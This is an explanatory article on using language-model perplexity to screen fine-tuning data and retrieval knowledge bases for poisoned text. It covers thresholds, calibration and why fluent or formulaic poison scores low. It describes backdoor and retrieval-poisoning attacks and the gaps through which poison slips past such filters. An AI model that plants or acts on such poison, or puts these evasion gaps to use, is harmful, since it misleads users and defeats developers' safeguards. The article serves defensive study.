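# Using language model perplexity to find poisoned or anomalous text in fine-tuning data and retrieval knowledge bases

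## What is a perplexity filter, and what is it meant to find?

A perplexity filter flags or removes text to which a trusted language model assigns a low probability. Developers can run one over a dataset before training a model on it, or over a collection of documents before a model uses them to answer questions. They usually do this as a defence, because outsiders write much of the text that an organisation's models learn from and read, and a few may have written it to change what a model does. Nobody can check several million documents by hand, so a score that software can compute for every document, without labelled examples of past attacks, is an attractive first check. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists perplexity-based defences among the ways to detect anomalous input to a deployed model, and warns that detecting poisoned data within a large training corpus "may be very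 difficult".

### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a figure in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the fragment "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

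To score a document, software feeds the real text to a scoring model and notes, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next. The model generates nothing and its weights stay as they were. Minus the logarithm of each probability is the token's negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is zero for a token the model was certain of and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Adding up the NLLs would make every long document look worse than a short one, so the score uses their mean. Perplexity is the exponential of that mean. For a document of n tokens:

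$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Take the sentence "The water is very clear", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a scoring model gives the probabilities below. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The out-of-place word in the last row comes from an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025).)

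| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| water | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| very | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| clear | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| *refrigerator*, in place of "clear" | 0.00002 | 10.82 |

The five NLLs of the original sentence add up to 9.21. Their mean is 1.84, so the perplexity is the exponential of 1.84, or 6.3. This can be read as the model being as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about six equally likely tokens. With "refrigerator" at the end, the sum is 18.42, the mean is 3.68 and the perplexity is 39.8.

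The swapped word multiplies the score by more than six only because the sentence is so short. The swap made one token 10,000 times less probable, which multiplies the perplexity of a five-token text by the fifth root of 10,000. In a 100-token text, the multiplier would be the hundredth root, an increase of about 10%. The real effect could be larger if the odd word came in the middle of the text, because it would also disturb the predictions that follow it. A short burst of strange text inside a long, ordinary document can therefore leave the document's score almost unchanged.

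Perplexity has no natural scale. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* measures GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The perplexity is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap, which gives the model more preceding text to predict from. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) counts a model's output as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100. These figures don't carry over to other set-ups, because perplexity also depends on how the scoring model splits text into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokeniser. The scoring model must also predict from left to right. Perplexity in this sense is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in gaps using the words on both sides.

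### Where outside text enters a system

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a harmful example can keep influencing answers after the developer has deleted the file it came from. NIST calls the power to insert or alter training examples "training data control". Who has it depends on where the examples come from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors. An attacker could be among them, though the paper adds that the practicality of such an attack is less well studied than that of tampering with the public web. Anyone who publishes online can get text into a dataset that a developer scrapes from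 the web. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes people who discuss posting corrupted material in protest, hoping that future models will absorb it. The article describes the danger as greater for specialised systems in hospitals and banks, which often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever turns the user's question and each document in the knowledge base into lists of numbers. It picks the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives their text to the language model along with the question. This does not change the model's weights, so a poisoned document has an effect only when the retriever fetches it, and deleting the document ends the effect. A filter can therefore check a document both when it enters the knowledge base and when the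 retriever selects it, whereas a filter on fine-tuning data has to work before training starts.

NIST calls the ability to alter what a model reads at answer time "resource control", and many people have it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) mentions Wikipedia editors, website owners, and insiders who can add files to a company's private collection. AI search tools use the open web as a kind of knowledge base. Arab 48's *دراسة تحذّر من سهولة التلاعب بمخرجات الذكاء الاصطناعي عبر محتوى المستخدمين* (2026) reports a Cornell University study that found these tools cite user-written content in about half of queries, and that a passage of at most 13 words on a site such as Reddit can be enough to sway some answers.

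The BBC journalist Thomas Germain planted a false claim online himself. In his account, which SoylentNews reproduced, he spent 20 minutes writing a post on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that does not exist. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the claim to users. Germain targeted the tools' web search, not their training data. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records the episode.

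Attackers poison text for different purposes. In fine-tuning data, they usually want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally the rest of the time. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes fine-tuning data poisoned to make a model refuse safe requests. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues sort published attacks on knowledge bases by aim: a chosen wrong answer to a particular question (the stock example is "Tim Cook" as the chief executive of OpenAI), a refusal to answer particular questions, or a refusal whenever the question contains a trigger.

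Poisoned text can be a tiny part of a training set or knowledge base. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In fine-tuning, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Zou and colleagues added five poisoned texts per target question to a knowledge base of 2,681,468 clean texts and got the answer they wanted for 97% of the questions.

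### Improbable text and harmful text

Perplexity measures how well the scoring model predicted a document, not who wrote it or why. A filter built on it will therefore find improbable text, whether or not that text is harmful.

Much of the text that a perplexity filter flags is merely anomalous, meaning that it differs from the rest of the collection without anyone having intended harm. A converter may have turned accented letters into strings of symbols, a faulty program may have filled a file with random characters, or an English dataset may accidentally include a page in Finnish. Removing such documents can be worthwhile, but it is little evidence that the filter would stop an attack. The filter also misses some anomalies. A well-written article about gardening is off-topic in a collection of legal contracts, but a general-purpose scoring model would not normally give it a high perplexity,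 because each sentence follows naturally from the last. A multilingual model may give the Finnish page an ordinary score. Gibberish that repeats one phrase becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions and can score lower than good prose.

Poisoned text varies just as much in perplexity. The documents that Souly and colleagues used in their largest experiments end in several hundred tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary, which is about as improbable as text gets. Germain's blog post, also written to mislead a model, is fluent English by a professional writer. Its falsehood does not make it much easier for a filter to detect. Jurafsky and Martin note that training teaches a model to produce predictable, coherent text and has no means of enforcing truth. A scoring model trained on a lot of business news might well give "Tim Cook" a low probability after "the chief executive of OpenAI is",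 but this is one improbable name in a passage of perhaps a hundred tokens, and averaging dilutes most of its effect on the score.

A perplexity filter aimed at attacks therefore relies on an assumption about how attackers write. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) states that low perplexity indicates good text that is probably benign, while high perplexity indicates poor text that is more likely to be poisoned. This assumption can fail. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used the model Llama-2-7B to score 495 clean passages and 275 poisoned ones for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. The clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so such a wide spread means a few clean passages had extremely high scores. The poisoned passages clustered around 12.2,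 with a standard deviation of 2.1. A filter that removed the highest-perplexity passages in this collection would have removed clean ones.

### Counting a filter's errors

Suppose a developer runs a filter over 10,000 documents, 100 of which are poisoned, and someone who knows which ones are poisoned counts the results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 (true positives) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
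| Clean | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean documents that the filter flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that it fails to flag, here 20%. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%, so a person reviewing the flagged documents would find roughly six clean ones for every poisoned one.

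Precision depends heavily on how common poison is. On a test set of 100 poisoned and 100 clean documents, the same filter, with the same two error rates, would flag 80 poisoned documents and 5 clean ones, for a precision of 94%. Researchers often test on sets with a much higher share of poison than real collections have, so high precision on such a test is a poor guide to how many of the flagged documents will be poisoned in practice.

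A low miss rate can also be misleading, because the number of poisoned documents a filter misses may matter more than the fraction it catches. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. A filter that caught 90% of 2,500 such documents would still miss 250.

All of these figures describe the filter at one threshold, the perplexity above which it flags a document. A lower threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean text. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the FPR for every possible threshold (the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve) and report the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means every poisoned document scores above every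 clean one, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means poisoned text tends to score lower than clean text.

The AUROC doesn't show how a filter performs at a particular threshold. Suppose two poisoned documents have perplexities of 40 and 15, and three clean ones have 10, 12 and 30. The poisoned document scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean document, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 35 catches one poisoned document and flags no clean ones, while a threshold of 14 catches both poisoned documents but also flags one of the three clean ones. The threshold a developer deploys, together with the FPR and miss rate it produces, is the filter's operating point. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on defences against poisoned RAG documents, takes its title from the gap between AUROC and operating point. A good AUROC shows that a workable threshold may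 exist, but the developer still has to find it, usually without knowing which documents are poisoned.

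## How does a perplexity score become a decision to remove a document?

Perplexity filters began as a way to sort web text by quality. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built training data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple language model on Wikipedia to predict each token from the previous four. They scored web pages with these models and split each language's pages into three equal groups by perplexity. Journalism tended to fall in the lowest-perplexity group. Lists of keywords scored high, but so did some good blog comments and specialist forums, because their vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. The team did not use the score to delete any pages, because some high-perplexity text might be useful.

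In 2023, researchers used perplexity to detect adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests with an added string of tokens that a search program has found to make a chatbot comply. The strings are usually gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 such prompts in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, and nearly 90% had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a similar filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Work on RAG later applied the method to stored documents. For example, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) use GPT-2 perplexity as a baseline for their own defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask*.

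### The procedure

For a filter that gives each document one score, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a scoring model, and keep the same version of it and its tokeniser throughout.
2. Convert each document to tokens, and shorten or divide any document that exceeds the model's maximum input.
3. Compute the document's mean NLL.
4. Do the same for a calibration sample, a set of documents believed to be clean.
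5. Use the calibration scores to set a threshold.
6. Score the documents under suspicion, and remove, quarantine or review those that cross the threshold.

The second step is easy to get wrong for long documents because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens. If the software keeps only the first 1,024, an attacker's text further down doesn't affect the score. Scoring the document in overlapping blocks and averaging the NLLs of all its tokens avoids this problem. With either method, the calibration documents need the same treatment, because the amount of text before each token affects the score.

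Mean NLL and perplexity rank documents in the same order, since one rises whenever the other does, but they need different threshold values. A perplexity of 200, for example, is a mean NLL of 5.3. Papers sometimes use the word "perplexity" for both. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, which proposes a filter called RAGuard, defines its "perplexity score" as a mean NLL.

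### Setting the threshold

Suppose the calibration sample has 20 clean documents with these (invented) perplexities:

8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 21, 23, 25, 28, 32, 38, 46, 61, 240

Five new documents then arrive, with perplexities of 14, 35, 52, 180 and 900. What the filter flags depends on the rule.

| Rule | Threshold | New documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 200 | 900 |
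| Highest clean score | 240 | 900 |
| 95th percentile of clean scores | 61 | 180, 900 |
| 90th percentile of clean scores | 46 | 52, 180, 900 |
| Inspect the top two | none | 900, 180 |

Under the 95th-percentile rule, the threshold is the 19th-lowest of the 20 clean scores, which is 61. One clean document, or 5% of the sample, scores above it. (Many statistics packages interpolate between the 19th and 20th scores and would give about 70.) The 90th-percentile threshold is the 18th-lowest score, 46, and two clean documents score above it.

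The simplest rule is to remove any document whose perplexity exceeds a fixed threshold, usually chosen from experience with a particular attack. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) sets a GPT-2 threshold of 200 because earlier work had found that documents poisoned with HotFlip, a method that searches over individual tokens, never scored below 1,000 on one collection. That leaves a wide margin for HotFlip but doesn't show whether the threshold would catch other kinds of poison. Alon and Kamfonas instead looked for the threshold with the highest F2 score on labelled data. F2 combines precision and recall, giving recall more weight. The best threshold was 997. On test data, a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2% and one of 400 scored 83.3%, while a classifier that used prompt length as well as perplexity reached 94.2%. This kind of tuning needs examples of the attack, which a developer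 worried about unknown poison doesn't have.

The highest-clean-score rule needs only clean text. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests without adversarial strings, and *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) does the same to avoid any false positives. The rule guarantees zero false positives only on the calibration sample. If a new clean document comes from the same source as n calibration documents, the chance that it outscores them all is 1/(n + 1), so 99 calibration documents give an expected false positive rate of 1%. Adding calibration documents lowers that rate but can only raise the threshold. One badly converted table with a perplexity of 5,000 would make the filter accept everything up to 5,000.

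A quantile, such as the 95th percentile, is less sensitive to one odd document and lets the developer choose an FPR in advance. *Cordyceps* (2026), a paper on poisoned fine-tuning data, scores 500 clean examples from outside its training set and uses the 95th and 90th percentiles as thresholds for FPRs of 5% and 10%. Its score is the largest fall in a sentence's perplexity when one word is deleted, but the calibration works the same way. A quantile threshold does not control the miss rate, which depends on the poisoned documents' scores.

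The FPR on new documents can also differ from the intended one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* set its GPT-2 threshold at the 99th percentile of at most 200 clean documents, so only about two documents lay above it. This threshold was meant to give an FPR of 1%, but the measured FPR averaged 0.3% across four collections. The threshold was therefore higher than intended, which can only raise the miss rate.

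A reviewer can avoid setting a threshold by ranking documents by perplexity and reading from the highest score down until time runs out. This keeps the workload predictable, but a high rank doesn't show that a document is poisoned, because even a clean collection has a top 100. *Someone Hid It* (2026) looked at where its altered documents would fall in such a ranking, using collections of about 50,000 documents. The alterations raised the documents' perplexity, but none scored above the highest-scoring original document. Most scored below the 100th-highest original, so deleting the top 100 documents, or 0.2% of the collection, would have missed most of them.

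None of these rules accounts for how harmful each kind of error is. In principle, a developer should block a document when the probability that it is poisoned is at least 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the harm from missing a poisoned document divided by the harm from blocking a clean one. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the cut-off is a probability of 10%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* applies this standard result to RAG and found no earlier defence that set its threshold by the harm expected in deployment. To use this cut-off, a developer must first convert perplexity into a probability of poisoning, which requires labelled examples of poisoned text and an estimate of how common poisoning is.

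A developer can respond to a flag without deleting the document. The paper also describes a filter that can pass its input, block it, or escalate it to a further check. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences, because their filter caught too many ordinary prompts to justify discarding every flagged one. For documents, quarantine is often the sensible default, because a quarantined document cannot affect a model and the developer can restore it if the flag was a mistake.

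### One tail or two

All the rules above flag only high scores. Statisticians call this a one-sided test, and for one extreme kind of poison it is the best test available. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for telling text generated by the scoring model from tokens drawn uniformly at random. To see why, suppose the vocabulary has V tokens. Random drawing gives every n-token text the same probability, V to the power of minus n. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities is then

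$$\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{random}}(x)} = n\,(\log V - \text{mean NLL})$$

For texts of a given length, the likelihood ratio depends only on the mean NLL. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same FPR can have a lower miss rate than a threshold on mean NLL. This result does not apply to fluent poison, which does not resemble randomly drawn tokens.

A two-sided test also flags unusually low scores, which indicate improbably smooth text. In the 20-document sample, a two-sided test with a total FPR of 10% allots 5% to each end and flags perplexities below 9 or above 61. A one-sided test with the same FPR flags everything above 46, so it catches the new document that scored 52, which the two-sided test misses. Checking for improbably smooth text therefore makes the filter less sensitive to strange text, unless the developer accepts more false positives.

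A two-sided test makes the most sense when a score can be abnormal in either direction. RAGuard uses one for the difference in mean NLL between the two halves of a document, which can be strongly positive or negative, and a one-sided test for the higher of the two means. At a setting of 2.5%, the two-sided test cuts 2.5% from each end, so about 5% of clean texts should fall outside the accepted range. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, the RAGuard paper, gives this share as at most 2.5%.

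When perplexity is computed over whole documents, the lowest-scoring ones often include the text a developer most wants to keep. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* tested poisoned passages on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, and found that they were more fluent than the clean passages. A filter for high perplexity missed all of them. According to the paper, flagging low perplexity instead would have penalised the most reliable clean passages.

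### Poison in the calibration sample

Calibration relies on documents that the developer believes are clean. If two of the 20 documents in the example were poisoned, with perplexities of 700 and 900 instead of 12 and 19, the 95th-percentile threshold would rise from 61 to 700, and the 90th-percentile threshold from 46 to 240. The new document that scored 180 would then pass under either rule.

More generally, suppose a filter flags the top share α of its calibration sample, and a share c of that sample is poison that scores higher than all the clean text. If c is smaller than α, the threshold still falls among the clean scores, and the filter flags (α − c)/(1 − c) of the clean documents. With α at 5% and c at 2%, it flags 3.1% of them, which is fewer than intended, but the filter still works. Once c reaches α, the threshold falls among the poison scores and the filter starts to accept poison.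 Under the highest-clean-score rule, a single poisoned document is enough to cause this. Fluent poison in the sample does much less damage, because its low scores pull the threshold down slightly and add only a few false positives.

RAGuard draws its calibration sample at random from the knowledge base it is protecting, so the sample can contain poison. The risk is small in a very large collection. If an attacker added 500 poisoned texts to the 2.68 million clean ones in Natural Questions, a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.19 of them on average. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* uses smaller test collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, and between 1.5% and 2.3% of each is poison. A random sample from one of them would probably contain more poison than the 1% that the paper's 99th-percentile threshold is meant to cut off. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that its calibration set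 contains no poison. A developer can get closer to a clean set by using documents from before outsiders had access, or by reading the highest-scoring calibration documents before setting the threshold. The sample should still resemble the documents to be screened, because a threshold based on encyclopaedia articles would flag a lot of ordinary chat.

### Choosing the scoring model

Much of the research uses GPT-2, although it dates from 2019 and far better language models exist. Calculating perplexity requires the probability of every token in the document, and *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* notes that commercial models accessed over the internet do not provide these probabilities. Anyone can download GPT-2, and its smallest version has only 124 million parameters, so it runs on an ordinary computer. Alon and Kamfonas add that its training text came mostly from web pages that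 people had selected for quality, which makes it a reasonable model of ordinary writing. Researchers also keep using GPT-2 out of habit, since using the same model makes their results easier to compare with earlier ones.

A larger or newer model usually predicts ordinary text better, so clean scores fall and the developer has to recalibrate the threshold. The improvement should be greatest where GPT-2 is weakest, such as on computer code, languages other than English, and names that became common after 2019, which could remove some false positives. But a better model also predicts fluent poison better, so the gap between poisoned and clean text may not widen. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* used Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model about ten times the size of the smallest GPT-2, to separate real chatbot queries from 128 machine-optimised strings almost perfectly, but the test was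 easy because the strings were gibberish. Jain and colleagues had each of five chat models screen its own prompts, using the same rule to set the threshold, and the share of ordinary prompts that passed ranged from 89% to 97% depending on the model.

Perplexity depends on the tokeniser, so a threshold set for one model is of little use for another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) lists this lack of comparability among its objections to perplexity from large language models. Suppose two models assign the same sentence the same probability, with a total NLL of 24. One tokeniser splits the sentence into 8 tokens, giving a mean NLL of 3 and a perplexity of 20.1, while the other splits it into 12, giving a mean of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the models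 would still differ in which texts they assign high probability.

The worst model to score with is one that has already trained on the suspect data. Training lowers the NLL of the training text, which is what the filter measures, so a model fine-tuned on poisoned examples may assign them unusually high probability, especially if many of them share a trigger or a stock response. The developer should score the data before fine-tuning, with the original model or an unrelated one. This is not a complete safeguard, because a model trained on the public web may have already trained on the same poison.

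### Screening at ingestion or at query time

Filtering fine-tuning data takes little computation compared with training. As a rule of thumb, scoring takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Scoring a dataset with the smallest GPT-2 therefore takes less than 1% of the computation needed to train all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on it once.

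In a RAG system, the computing time a filter needs depends on whether it scores documents as they enter the knowledge base (ingestion) or each time the retriever selects them (query time). *Ranking Is Not Deciding* timed query-time scoring on a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 5700G processor and no graphics card. GPT-2 took 503 milliseconds per query to score ten retrieved documents, which is a noticeable delay for someone waiting for an answer.

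At the same speed, scoring all 2,681,468 documents in Natural Questions at ingestion would take about 37 hours, and scoring the 57,638 in FiQA would take about 48 minutes. Scoring at query time would use as much computing time as the full Natural Questions pass after roughly 268,000 queries. These are rough estimates, because document lengths vary and a graphics card would be much faster. Simpler scoring models are also faster. Based on figures from Wenzek and colleagues, their Wikipedia model takes about 3 milliseconds per web page on a single processor core, excluding tokenization.

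A whole-document score does not depend on the user's question, so a system can compute it once at ingestion and look it up at query time with negligible delay. Storing the scores also lets the developer change the threshold later without rescoring every document, although a new scoring model would require rescoring. The system must still score documents at query time if it has never stored them, as with live web results, or if they may have changed since the last check.

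False positives are also harder to recover from at ingestion, because a wrongly removed document is unavailable for every later answer and nobody may notice. At query time, the system can use other documents instead. RAGuard retrieves more documents than the model needs, filters them, and passes on the most relevant ones that remain. If the filter removes every document, RAGuard retrieves a larger set, for example twice as many, and tries again.

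## Why should poisoned text look improbable, and when does it not?

Flagging documents with high perplexity assumes, however the threshold is set, that poisoned documents tend to score higher than clean ones. A text's perplexity depends on both how unusual its source is and how varied that source's writing is, and the score mixes the two. The usual argument, that a model trained on ordinary text should assign a low probability to text from an unusual source, covers only the first factor.

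### Entropy plus divergence

Let P be a source of text, such as the contributors to an encyclopaedia or one attacker's method of writing poison, and let q be the scoring model. The average NLL of documents from P is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log q(x)] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)$$

H(P), the source's entropy, is the average NLL that its text would get from a perfect model of that source, so it measures how inherently unpredictable the text is. KL(P‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra NLL that comes from scoring with q instead of the perfect model. It is zero if q matches the source and positive otherwise. The formula follows from writing −log q(x) as −log P(x) + log(P(x)/q(x)) and averaging each part over documents from P. The figures below are per token and in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

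The filter uses the sum of entropy and divergence, but only the divergence measures how foreign a source is to the scoring model. Training lowers the divergence from the training source but cannot change that source's entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, note that entropy is therefore easy to ignore during training, although it can vary widely between datasets.

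Here are five sources with invented figures, except that the entropy of the random tokens follows from the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

| Source | Entropy | Divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied clean articles | 4.0 | 0.1 | 60 |
| Formulaic poison | 2.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Clean text in a dialect | 4.0 | 1.0 | 148 |
| Clean columns of three-digit numbers | 6.9 | 0.1 | 1,097 |
| Tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary | 10.8 | any | at least 50,257 |

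The formulaic poison diverges from the scoring model five times as much as the clean articles do, yet its perplexity is a third of theirs. Its divergence would have to reach 1.6 for its average NLL to match theirs.

These are averages, and individual documents vary. Suppose the documents' mean NLLs are normally distributed within each source, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for the clean articles and 0.2 for the poison. A random poisoned document would then score lower than a random clean one 86% of the time, so a detector that flags high scores would have an AUROC of 0.14. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show more generally that when the gap between the averages is large compared with the spread of the scores, a test that fails on average also fails for most individual pairs.

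Poisoned text is often formulaic for practical reasons. A backdoor may need hundreds of training examples that share a trigger and a response, and this repetition lowers their entropy. Language models also tend to write predictable text. A language model wrote the poisoned passages in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, and their perplexities were low and fell in a narrow range.

Random tokens have high perplexity under any model. If a source picks evenly among 50,257 tokens, even a perfect model of it can do no better than give each token a probability of 1/50,257. Gibberish is therefore an easy test for a perplexity filter. It scores high mostly because random text is inherently unpredictable, so catching it is little evidence that the filter can recognise an unfamiliar source that writes in sentences.

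### Harmless but improbable, harmful but probable

Under the formula, a harmless document can score high for two separate reasons. The first is entropy. If a tokeniser gives each three-digit number its own token, and a column of measurements is spread evenly from 000 to 999, the average NLL per number is at least 6.9. That corresponds to a perplexity of 1,000, which is about the threshold Alon and Kamfonas found best for catching adversarial prompts. A better scoring model would not help, because the next measurement is unpredictable. Lists of names, serial numbers and addresses have the same problem.

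Dialect scores high because of divergence. Its speakers may find it as predictable as others find the standard language, but the scoring model was trained on less of it. Technical terms score high for a similar reason, and a tokeniser may also split a rare term into several pieces that seldom appeared together in the training data. A model with broader training data would help here. Computer code scores high under a model trained on little of it, but a model trained on a lot of code may predict its rigid syntax more easily than prose.

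A harmful document can have low perplexity because the calculation doesn't check whether its claims are true. "The museum is closed on Mondays" and "The museum is closed on Tuesdays" are about equally probable to a model trained on no text about the museum. Many organisations build a knowledge base to hold facts that are missing from language models' training data, such as internal policies and recent events, so the scoring model has little basis for giving a false statement about them a lower probability than a true one. Even for well-known subjects, the model's probabilities reflect how often people write something, so a popular myth can get a higher probability than its correction.

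The score also does not reflect the writer's intent. In fine-tuning data, an attacker can pair an ordinary question with an ordinary-looking answer that is wrong for that question. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) excludes mislabelled data from its scope, partly because mislabelling does not primarily change the distribution of the inputs. A filter that scores only the questions would miss such an attack, and one that also scores the answers would catch it only if the model assigned the answers low probability.

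Bayes' rule shows what is missing. The odds that a document x is poisoned are

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid x)}{P(\text{clean}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{p_{\text{poison}}(x)}{p_{\text{clean}}(x)}$$

The scoring model roughly estimates p_clean(x), the probability that a clean source would produce this exact text, but not p_poison(x), the probability that an attacker would. A column of measurements is improbable from either source, so its low probability is no reason to suspect it. p_clean(x) alone is enough to identify poisoned text only in special cases, such as poison made of uniformly random tokens.

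### Likelihood as a test for outliers

Researchers have studied the same problem as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. An old proposal was to train a model of the data and reject any input to which it assigned a low probability. Much of the evidence against this comes from images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the average NLL per colour value, in bits, for new CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 and SVHN 2.389, so the model assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to new images of the kind it was trained on. These averages correspond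 to perplexities of roughly 11.0 and 5.2.

The effect also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time much as a language model predicts tokens, and in a variational autoencoder. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have made much difference either. Images of a single flat colour had the highest probability, at 0.589 bits. The effect did not run both ways, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher probability. The paper's explanation is that house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, and greying the images in either set made them more probable.

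Entropy offers a more general explanation. Images of house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so their entropy is presumably lower. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that this could lead even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 to assign higher probability to the house numbers. They did not measure the two entropies, which are hard to estimate for images.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead attribute the failure to models estimating the training distribution badly. They argue that a better estimate would not favour images from outside that distribution. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if two kinds of image never overlap, a perfect model of one would give the other zero probability, which real models don't do. In contrast, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argue in *Further Analysis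 of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a likelihood test can fail even when the model is well calibrated.

The disagreement matters for a perplexity filter because a better scoring model could fix bad estimates but not low entropy. For fluent poison, entropy seems the more important problem. An image of a house number can't be mistaken for a photograph of a horse, but an honest writer could have written almost any sentence in a fluent poisoned document, even if only by mistake. A perfect model of clean text would therefore give such sentences a reasonable probability.

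Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which outliers matter. Any score that ranks some texts as more suspicious than others will do badly against an attacker who writes the less suspicious ones. A developer who filters out high-perplexity text is assuming that the poison is hard to predict.

### Which changes in text it detects

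In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on one dataset and measured how well its perplexity separated that dataset from another. They distinguish a background shift, such as a change of style or domain, from a semantic shift, in which the features that determine a text's label change.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC |
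|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 0.987 |
| Longer film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 0.779 |
| Encyclopaedia entries in 4 categories | Entries in 10 other categories | 0.754 |
| News in 5 categories | News in 36 other categories | 0.602 |
| Longer film reviews (IMDB) | The same kind of review, edited to reverse its opinion | 0.535 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs with one misspelled word | 0.439 |
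| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs with "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 |

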